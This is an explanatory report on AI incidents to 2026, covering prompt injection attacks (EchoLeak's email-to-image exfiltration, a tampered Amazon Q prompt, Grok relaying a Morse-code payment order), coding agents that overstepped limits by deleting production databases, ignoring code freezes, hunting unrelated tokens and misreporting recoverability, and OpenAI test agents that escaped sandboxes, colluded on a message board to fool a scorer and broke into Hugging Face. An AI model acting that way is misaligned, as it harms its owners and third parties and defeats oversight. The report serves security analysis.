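In a ruling of 28 May 2026 that went further than any of these, a Munich court held Google directly liable for an AI Overview. Two publishers had complained that searches for their names together with the word "scam" produced an Overview linking them to fraud. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the Overview was Google's own statement, not a list of other people's, because it combined material from several sources into an answer that none of them contained. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges disagreed, finding that nothing told readers the content might be unreliable, according to Connor, a reporter for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The ruling is a preliminary injunction,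 and Google said it would appeal.

Correcting a false AI summary is harder than correcting a newspaper article because the search company's software writes a new summary for each query. The Munich publishers sent Google a formal legal warning and still got a similar answer on 10 February 2026. To comply with the injunction, Google has to stop its system from generating the claims again in different words. It risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

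## 2022 to 2026: instructions planted by attackers

Chris Bakke typed his instruction into the car dealer's chat window, so the one-dollar Tahoe is a case of *direct* prompt injection. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something that another person's AI system will read, such as an email, a web page or a bug report. The victim is usually the person using the system, who may never see the attacker's text.

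When Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, people mostly used it for jokes. A remote-jobs site had connected a Twitter bot to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and users found that the bot would post almost anything if they told it to ignore its instructions. The bot could only post, so the site suffered little more than embarrassment. Early in 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could also steer a chatbot through a web page it read.

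The targets became more valuable as companies connected models to private data. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists several examples. In 2024 a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant leak text from private channels. In 2025 a doctored bug report could make a coding assistant publish a developer's private files. Security firms built both attacks as demonstrations, and no theft by either method is publicly known. Researchers at 14 universities actually used the technique for their own benefit, hiding requests for a positive review in their papers in invisible white text in case a reviewer gave the paper to a language model.

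### From planted text to a loss

An indirect attack has four stages: someone plants the text, an AI system retrieves it, the model's next action changes, and somebody loses money or data. Planting text on the open web costs almost nothing, but the attacker has little control over what follows. An assistant that searches a mailbox loads only the messages that seem relevant to the user's question. Software that prepares a web page for a model may remove hidden text. If the text reaches the model, the attack still fails unless the model treats it as an instruction and has a tool that can carry it out. Even then, a spending limit or a request for confirmation can prevent the loss.

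Suppose 100,000 people use shopping agents, and one agent in ten comes across a page with a planted request for money. One in fifty of those 10,000 agents follows the request, and one in five of those can pay without asking its owner. The attacker gets 40 payments, worth $120 at $3 each or $200,000 at $5,000 each, although few owners would let an agent spend $5,000 without asking. Counting planted pages shows only how many requests attackers have published. A laboratory test that gives the page to a model measures how often the model follows the request, and only a victim's records can establish whether money was paid.

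### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, documents and chats. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

The attacker only had to send the employee an email, and she did not have to open it. When she later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could load the email alongside her company's files. The model then followed the email's instruction to copy sensitive details from those files into a web address in its answer. Her browser automatically contacted that address to load an image, which delivered the details to the attacker. Microsoft had defences against several of these steps, including a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links, but Aim found ways around them.

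Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before Aim published, and said that no customers had been affected. Outsiders can't check that statement, but no victim has come forward. EchoLeak remains a demonstrated vulnerability rather than a known attack, but it was severe and affected a product that many large companies use. Its severity score of 9.3 reflects how much damage an attack could do and how easily.

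The theft requires what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an assistant that can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, whatever the model does. Relying on the model to refuse is much riskier. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave 363 models a secret code and told them to protect it, and an AI agent steered by a researcher got the code out of 296 of them. A model counted as failing if it gave up the code even once, and the attacker addressed it directly, so the result doesn't measure how often an email like EchoLeak's would succeed.

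Microsoft closed the route that Aim had found. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for Google's AI security team that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company solves and moves on from. Researchers keep finding new routes. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four attacks on AI agents that separate teams published within about ten days in July 2026. In one of them, another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail by faking the click that starts a task. The fault was a missing check in conventional code, and the attacker did not need to inject an instruction.

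### Two tampered developer tools

Programmers' tools often have access to passwords, source code and cloud accounts, so one bad release can expose many organisations. Programmers had installed the code editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, nearly a million times. In July 2025 an outsider exploited an access token with excessive permissions to add a prompt to the extension's source code. The prompt instructed the assistant to erase the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it in a release on 17 July.

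Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the added code from running and that no customer resources were harmed. It issued a clean version a week later. The extension had nearly a million installations in total, but Amazon has not said how many had updated to the tampered release. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's poor security. That may explain why the code didn't work, but Amazon's checks still failed to stop a destructive instruction from reaching its customers.

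In February 2026 an attacker used planted text to get into the release process of another coding assistant, Cline. Cline's developers had set up a bot, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on the project's public page. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an instruction in a report's title could make the bot run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions. He said he had been trying to alert Cline since the start of January. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the bot within the hour but failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials.

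On 17 February someone used that credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line package with one extra line, which installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. The package stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, with some of those downloads probably coming from automated systems. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but it can have wide access to a machine, and these users had not asked for it. Nobody has documented stolen data or money. The harm was the unwanted software and the work of removing it, but the same access could have delivered something much worse.

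Amazon's intruder got in through an ordinary permissions mistake, then used a prompt to carry out the attack. If Khan's reconstruction is right, the attacker at Cline used a prompt to get in and an ordinary installation script to do the damage. A conventional review of access tokens could have stopped the attack on Amazon. Preventing the one on Cline also required deciding what a bot that reads strangers' text should have permission to run.

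### Grok and Bankrbot

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag it on X. Bankrbot is an AI agent that takes written orders on the same site and carries out cryptocurrency transactions. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok. According to Bankr, whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. But any stranger could get Grok's account to post a reply, which gave strangers some control over the wallet too.

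On 4 May 2026 an attacker used this to take 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts on X and the public record of the transfer. The attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated it into a plain payment instruction in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens to the attacker.

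The wallet also needed a membership token that unlocked larger transfers. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* report that the attacker had sent Grok's wallet this token as a gift, but CryptoSlate reports that the attacker had found it there beforehand. The attacker later deleted the message, and CryptoSlate could not examine its wording, so the exact instruction remains uncertain.

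OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* puts the value of the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives $174,000 at the time of the transfer. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had been returned. If so, the remaining loss was about $30,000 to $40,000. CryptoSlate relays reports that the attacker kept some of the tokens as an informal "bug bounty", a company's payment to someone who reports a security flaw. A group representing holders of the token rejected that description, called the transfer theft, and said the attacker had offered to return the money only after the community obtained his personal details.

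It is less clear who lost the money. Bankr said it did not hold the wallet's keys, and nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The holders of DRB negotiated over the missing 20%, although the tokens had been in Grok's wallet, not theirs. If the attacker had returned nothing, a court might first have had to decide who was entitled to sue.

An older version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing instructions to another. 0xDeployer said the developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent. As with Waymo's school-bus failures, repeating an old test on the new version could have revealed the problem. Bankr has since restored a stricter block. It also offers account owners a setting that disables orders from replies on X, but they have to turn it on themselves.

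Blocking Grok deals with only one untrustworthy source. Under the stricter form of least privilege that Bista and Willison discussed, a reply to a stranger could not have moved Grok's money at all. A limit on transfer size or a list of approved recipients would also have worked, provided that conventional code enforced it rather than the model.

Two weeks later, on 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets, and promised to reimburse them. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports that Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, again blamed the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. He linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker, though that is not necessarily the amount stolen. Bankr's announcement gave no cause, so this incident is weaker evidence of a loss from prompt injection than the 4 May transfer.

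### What searches of the web found

Several groups have searched websites for planted instructions. The largest published count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026), by academic and independent researchers. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then checked the matches to exclude articles that merely discussed prompt injection. This left 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, on 285 sites. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 sites.

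| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by asking for junk output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keeping personal or copyrighted material out of AI systems | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots, for example in sign-up forms | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

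An instruction can have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Most of the people who wrote the instructions seem to be website owners annoyed by AI companies' data collectors, rather than thieves. In the web archive, site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions, and visitors had placed fewer than 2%, in places such as comments. The most common wording is an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers.

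Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models summarised a page that contained one of these instructions. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the instruction in up to 8% of tests. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These figures apply to the crude instructions that people have posted, and a capable attacker would try others.

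Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching the same public archive. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away, including a page that never finishes loading. It found few attempts to steal data and little sophistication. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

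Both searches mostly cover the public web and depend on familiar wording. They could not have found the email in EchoLeak, and Google notes that the archive lacks most social media, where Grok's attacker posted. The low counts are therefore good evidence of how often attackers plant instructions on websites, but poor evidence of how often they send them by email.

Security companies' reports are more alarming, and the companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published twelve cases from its customers' traffic and its own monitoring. It graded the severity of each case by what the attacker seemed to want, without knowing whether any AI system had obeyed, so a hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as "critical". One part of the report, headed "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass",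 describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI reviewer's approval. Later in the report, Unit 42 writes that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad-checking system in use.

In April, Forcepoint, another security company, published ten cases in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Sewani concludes that every case follows a sequence that ends in a real-world action, but he documents no victim. The text in one case, which he classes as theft of access keys, also tells AI systems not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Whoever wrote it may just have wanted to keep AI systems from solving a puzzle. In another case, a website's hidden text says that the copyright owner forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page. Sewani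 treats this as an attack, while Khodayari and colleagues count such instructions as a defence.

The reports also overlap, so adding up their cases would count some twice. For example, a site with a hidden request for a $5,000 PayPal payment appears in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's.

### Zscaler's payment scam

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* comes closest to showing a theft carried out through instructions planted on ordinary websites. Zscaler, which also sells security products, found a site posing as software documentation. Hidden text on the site told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told AI systems to treat it as the real DeBank site.

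Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money, and ran it with 26 different models. Four of them (15%) paid. That rate may not hold for agents in use, because people use some models far more than others and many agents cannot spend money. One model accepted the imitation DeBank site as real when shown it alongside other websites, and another did when shown it alone. No model was fooled when the real site was available for comparison.

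Zscaler wrote that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact", although it ran them in a sandbox. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an agent made it.

A machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, says the campaigns caused financial losses and classifies the harm as realised. Zscaler's report, however, does not name anyone who lost money.

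Small thefts could still be happening unnoticed. Amit Banker, a director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, since a payment of $1 to $5 is unlikely to set off a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit. Few people would report losing $3, and some would never connect the loss with their agent. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence against small thefts but stronger evidence against frequent large ones, because someone who lost $5,000 would probably complain to a bank.

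### Criminals who use AI as their own tool

News reports often group these attacks with crimes committed by the AI system's own user. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers, whom it calls GTG-1002, had used its coding agent against about 30 technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got the agent to carry out 80% to 90% of the campaign by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list this among cases in which attackers overrode a model's core instructions, which fairly describes how the hackers got past the model's safeguards.

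But the hackers were the agent's users, and they could attack organisations that had no AI systems. A bank could have tested every model it used and still been a victim. Its protection would have come from conventional security and from Anthropic's monitoring of how customers used the agent. Counting such campaigns as prompt injection would overstate prompt injection's share of realised harms and wrongly imply that companies could have prevented these attacks by testing their own AI systems.

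## 2025 to 2026: agents that did damage without an attacker

The intruders at Amazon Q and Cline had to tamper with a coding assistant before it could harm anyone. Other agents, while working on tasks their owners had set, have destroyed data or given away money with no outsider involved. Four well-documented cases involve coding agents, which write software and can run commands on live systems. Two more involve personal agents, one with access to an email account and one with a cryptocurrency wallet.

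### Replit and SaaStr

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software. In July 2025 he was building an app for it on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from a user's descriptions (*vibe coding*). Nine days and more than 100 hours into the project, the agent deleted the app's production database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles.

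Lemkin had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Engineering teams can enforce a freeze with software that rejects changes, but Replit had no such lock. Lemkin could only type the freeze as an instruction to the agent, which he repeated eleven times in capital letters. The preview and live versions of his app also shared one database, which the agent could change during any development session. Lemkin had assumed that the preview version had its own.

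According to SaaStr, the deletion followed database queries that came back empty. The agent then ran "db:push", according to messages reproduced in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. Programmers normally use this command to make a database's structure match their code. The agent first told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it. It later wrote that it had run the command without permission because it "panicked". It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he eventually got it back.

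Fortune (2025) and many other outlets reported the agent's admission, and SaaStr accused it of trying to conceal the deletion. The agent's messages are poor evidence of a motive, because a language model generates a plausible explanation for a mistake in the same way as it generates any other text. Missing information is a simpler explanation than deceit for the claim about recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget. Cursor's support bot had likewise stated a device policy that did not exist. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide described the rollback feature, so Lemkin, who nearly lost the data a second time because he believed the agent's claim, could have checked it himself.

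Replit announced changes within days. It separated development databases from production ones and limited the agent to the development copy by default. It also added one-click restoration, gave the agent Replit's recovery documentation, and planned a mode for discussing a project without the agent changing anything. Replit's current documentation confirms that agent sessions connect to the development database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that users still could not enforce a true code freeze. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin was to receive compensation.

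### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a coding agent called Kiro and also uses it internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused an AWS outage the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours.

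The newspaper also reported that AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineer running them, with the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Employees described another recent outage involving Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

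Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the December interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer's account more access than intended. It argued that the involvement of AI was a coincidence because the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that Kiro asks by default for authorisation before it acts. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

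Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company, so the dispute was partly about which division had the problem.

Amazon sells Kiro to the customers it was reassuring, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous, so either version could be biased. But the two versions agree on most of the facts. The agent's account had excessive permissions, the agent used them to delete something, and nobody else reviewed the change.

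Amazon's argument is the strongest objection to counting such events as AI failures. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whatever Kiro proposed, and peer review would stop a careless engineer as well as an agent. But that does not make Kiro's involvement a coincidence. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an agent did. Kiro chose to delete the environment from among the actions that permissions allowed, and it did so while working on a different problem. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if a programmer wrote that step into it.

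Settling the question would require comparing how often agents and engineers with the same permissions make destructive choices. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the public statements include no rates. It is also unclear from them whether an engineer approved the deletion or had switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation. If an engineer approved it, the incident was partly a case of misread output, as when a driver trusts Autopilot too much.

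### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering, blamed himself for a similar loss. He published a postmortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in his newsletter alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS.

Both projects used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of the resources it believes it manages. If the file is missing, Terraform assumes that nothing exists yet. If someone gives it a different file, the same command affects different resources. The deletion took several steps:

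1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new website in the same setup as the course platform. Claude had advised keeping them separate.
2. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform started building everything again, and he stopped it after it had created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied an archive with the old state file to the new computer.
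4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file, as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network and the servers. It also removed the automatic backups, because AWS had tied them to the database. One table held 1,943,200 rows, and the platform stored two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. The support staff found a backup that did not appear on his screen and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

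Fortune (2026) traces the disaster to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but the later swap of the state file put the live platform at risk. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, was watching throughout. But he judged the proposed command by its general logic without knowing which state file it would use. Terraform normally prints the resources it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes". His timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips this confirmation.

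Agents no longer run Terraform commands for Grigorev, and he reviews each plan himself. He has moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection, and keeps backups that Terraform does not control. Every night, software restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a query to check that the backup works.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, on 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task for the company in *staging*, a test copy of the live system.

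The agent ran into a credential mismatch. As bubbles.town describes it, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It lacked the necessary access, so it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed deleting production volumes. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation and kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so a single request erased both the live database and those backups.

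Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted months of data and caused a 30-hour outage. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that some of his customers could not run their businesses without the software.

Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway later recovered the data and changed its system to delay deletions. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but that full reconstruction would take weeks. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". If Railway's recovery was complete, most of the lasting harm came from the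 outage and cleanup.

Crane blamed "systemic failures" at both the AI and the cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. He also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed instead of verifying and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. Like the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked", this explanation was generated afterwards on request, but it does fit the sequence of events.

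Amazon's objection is weaker in this case because an ordinary script stops with an error when its credential fails, instead of searching other files for one that works. The token's excessive authority and the missing confirmation were still conventional security faults, and a thief who found the token could have done the same damage. Because an agent may find credentials it was never given, least privilege has to cover every credential it can read, not only the access the company granted.

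### A wallet and an inbox

Two incidents in February 2026 involved OpenClaw, the agent that someone had slipped into Cline's package that month. In both cases, the owner had installed the agent deliberately, and it acted after losing information it needed.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave his OpenClaw agent an account on X and a wallet with $50,000. Strangers created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, Lobstar Wilde, and gave the agent 5% of the supply. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published in his newsletter pashpashpash, Pash explains that the agent's session crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. He started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent learned from them that it had a habit of sending small gifts of the cryptocurrency to people who asked for money, but not that it already owned 52 million units.

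A stranger then asked for about $320. The agent bought roughly $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook all 52 million units for the new purchase and sent them to him. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transfer at $441,000, which is a market price multiplied by a very large holding. SolanaFloor reported that the recipient got only about $40,000 when he sold. Pash first suspected prompt injection but concluded that it was an accident. The stranger had openly asked for a much smaller sum. Pash's account is the main evidence for the cause. The publicity also brought the wallet trading fees, and he wrote that it held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

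Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to her explanation in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, her inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the program shortens older parts of a session to make room for new text. Her instruction was lost in the process, and the agent started deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

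Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had also removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's settings and thought she might have missed one, so the lost instruction may not be the only cause. Accounts of the damage differ. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database) says only that the agent "tried to" delete emails.

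### What a careful new employee would have checked

A new employee who knew little about these systems could have avoided most of the losses by asking a simple question or running a read-only command.

| Case | What to check first | What the answer would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Is this the live database, and does the freeze cover this command? | Yes to both |
| Kiro | Do customers use this environment, and does a colleague agree to delete it? | Customers used it; nobody had been asked to review the change |
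| DataTalks.Club | What exactly will this command delete? | The whole course platform |
| PocketOS | What does this volume hold, and what is this token for? | The production data; managing web domains |
| Lobstar Wilde | How much did the wallet hold before the purchase? | Almost all of the 52 million units |
| OpenClaw inbox | Has Yue approved these deletions? | No |

At the OECD's valuation, $300 would have bought about 35,000 units of the cryptocurrency, so a balance of 52 million should have looked wrong even to someone who had forgotten the earlier gift.

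Some checks would have been harder than the table suggests. A new employee on Lemkin's project might have shared his belief that the preview had its own database. At DataTalks.Club, an expert saw the proposed command and let it run. Too little is public about the Kiro incident to say what information the agent had. Employers also usually withhold production access from newcomers at first and have someone review their work, rather than relying on their caution alone. Most of the fixes after these incidents were similar restrictions.

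Such restrictions matter more as tasks get longer. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that is 95% accurate at each step becomes chaotic over a 20-step task. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance rises to 82%, which still leaves an error in nearly one task in five. Most such errors are harmless because someone can undo them, so it makes sense to put the strictest controls on the few steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting a backup or sending money.

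Written instructions are a poor substitute for those controls. Lemkin, Crane and Yue had all given their agents rules against the action that did the damage. The Replit and PocketOS agents broke those rules, and Yue's rule was apparently no longer in the text the model received. A permission to read and label emails but not delete them would still have applied after compaction, because the email service would have enforced it.

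An access review can find a shared database or a token with too many permissions, but it does not show how often an agent will skip a check. Controlled reruns of such incidents can measure that better, provided the conditions are realistic. Yue said she had grown overconfident because her agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but only her much larger real inbox triggered compaction. A disposable copy as large as her real inbox would have been a better test, since it could have exposed the problem before any real email was at risk.

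## 2026: AI laboratories' agents inside other organisations' systems

Testing an agent on a disposable copy of a system protects the real system only if the agent can't reach anything outside the copy. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tests to find out how dangerous its models were when the agents it was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no outsider had planted an instruction.

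### The test and the message board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by breaking into a target program and retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the company's other systems.

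The instructions allowed an agent to use only one specified weakness in each target, and in many tasks that weakness could not lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the targets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on the investigation. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, have never been solved by any model. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scoring did not check which weakness an agent had used, so a task could count as solved even if the agent had used a different one.

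Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to pass. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages to all the sandboxes. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed in these messages.

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents reached the internet through flaws in the shared service.

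### Three days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day agents got into the company's internal systems, and about 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. They changed one private repository, but the change never reached a released product. They also used a customer's account at another, unnamed company, and broke into a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal.

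Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and when it published the statement it did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The incident caused actual harm, although neither company has given a figure for the cost.

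When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's commands, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI had switched off similar filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
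| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up the message board |
| 11 | Agents first get into Hugging Face's internal systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to the hacking tests |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
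| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face disclosed the first intrusion five days after it happened. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and discovered this partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a later break-in by agents at OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack on its systems, and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

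Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. It had reported the intrusion to the police. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

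### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face and METR disagree about the agents' goal. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

METR had better evidence on this point because OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' *chain of thought*, the text a model generates while working out what to do next. This text came before the actions it concerns, whereas the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked" came after the deletion. The chain of thought may still leave out some of what influenced a model's choices.

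The transcripts show that the attack stemmed from a mistaken belief about scoring. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up, and hoped that records of earlier test runs on Hugging Face would show them how it worked.

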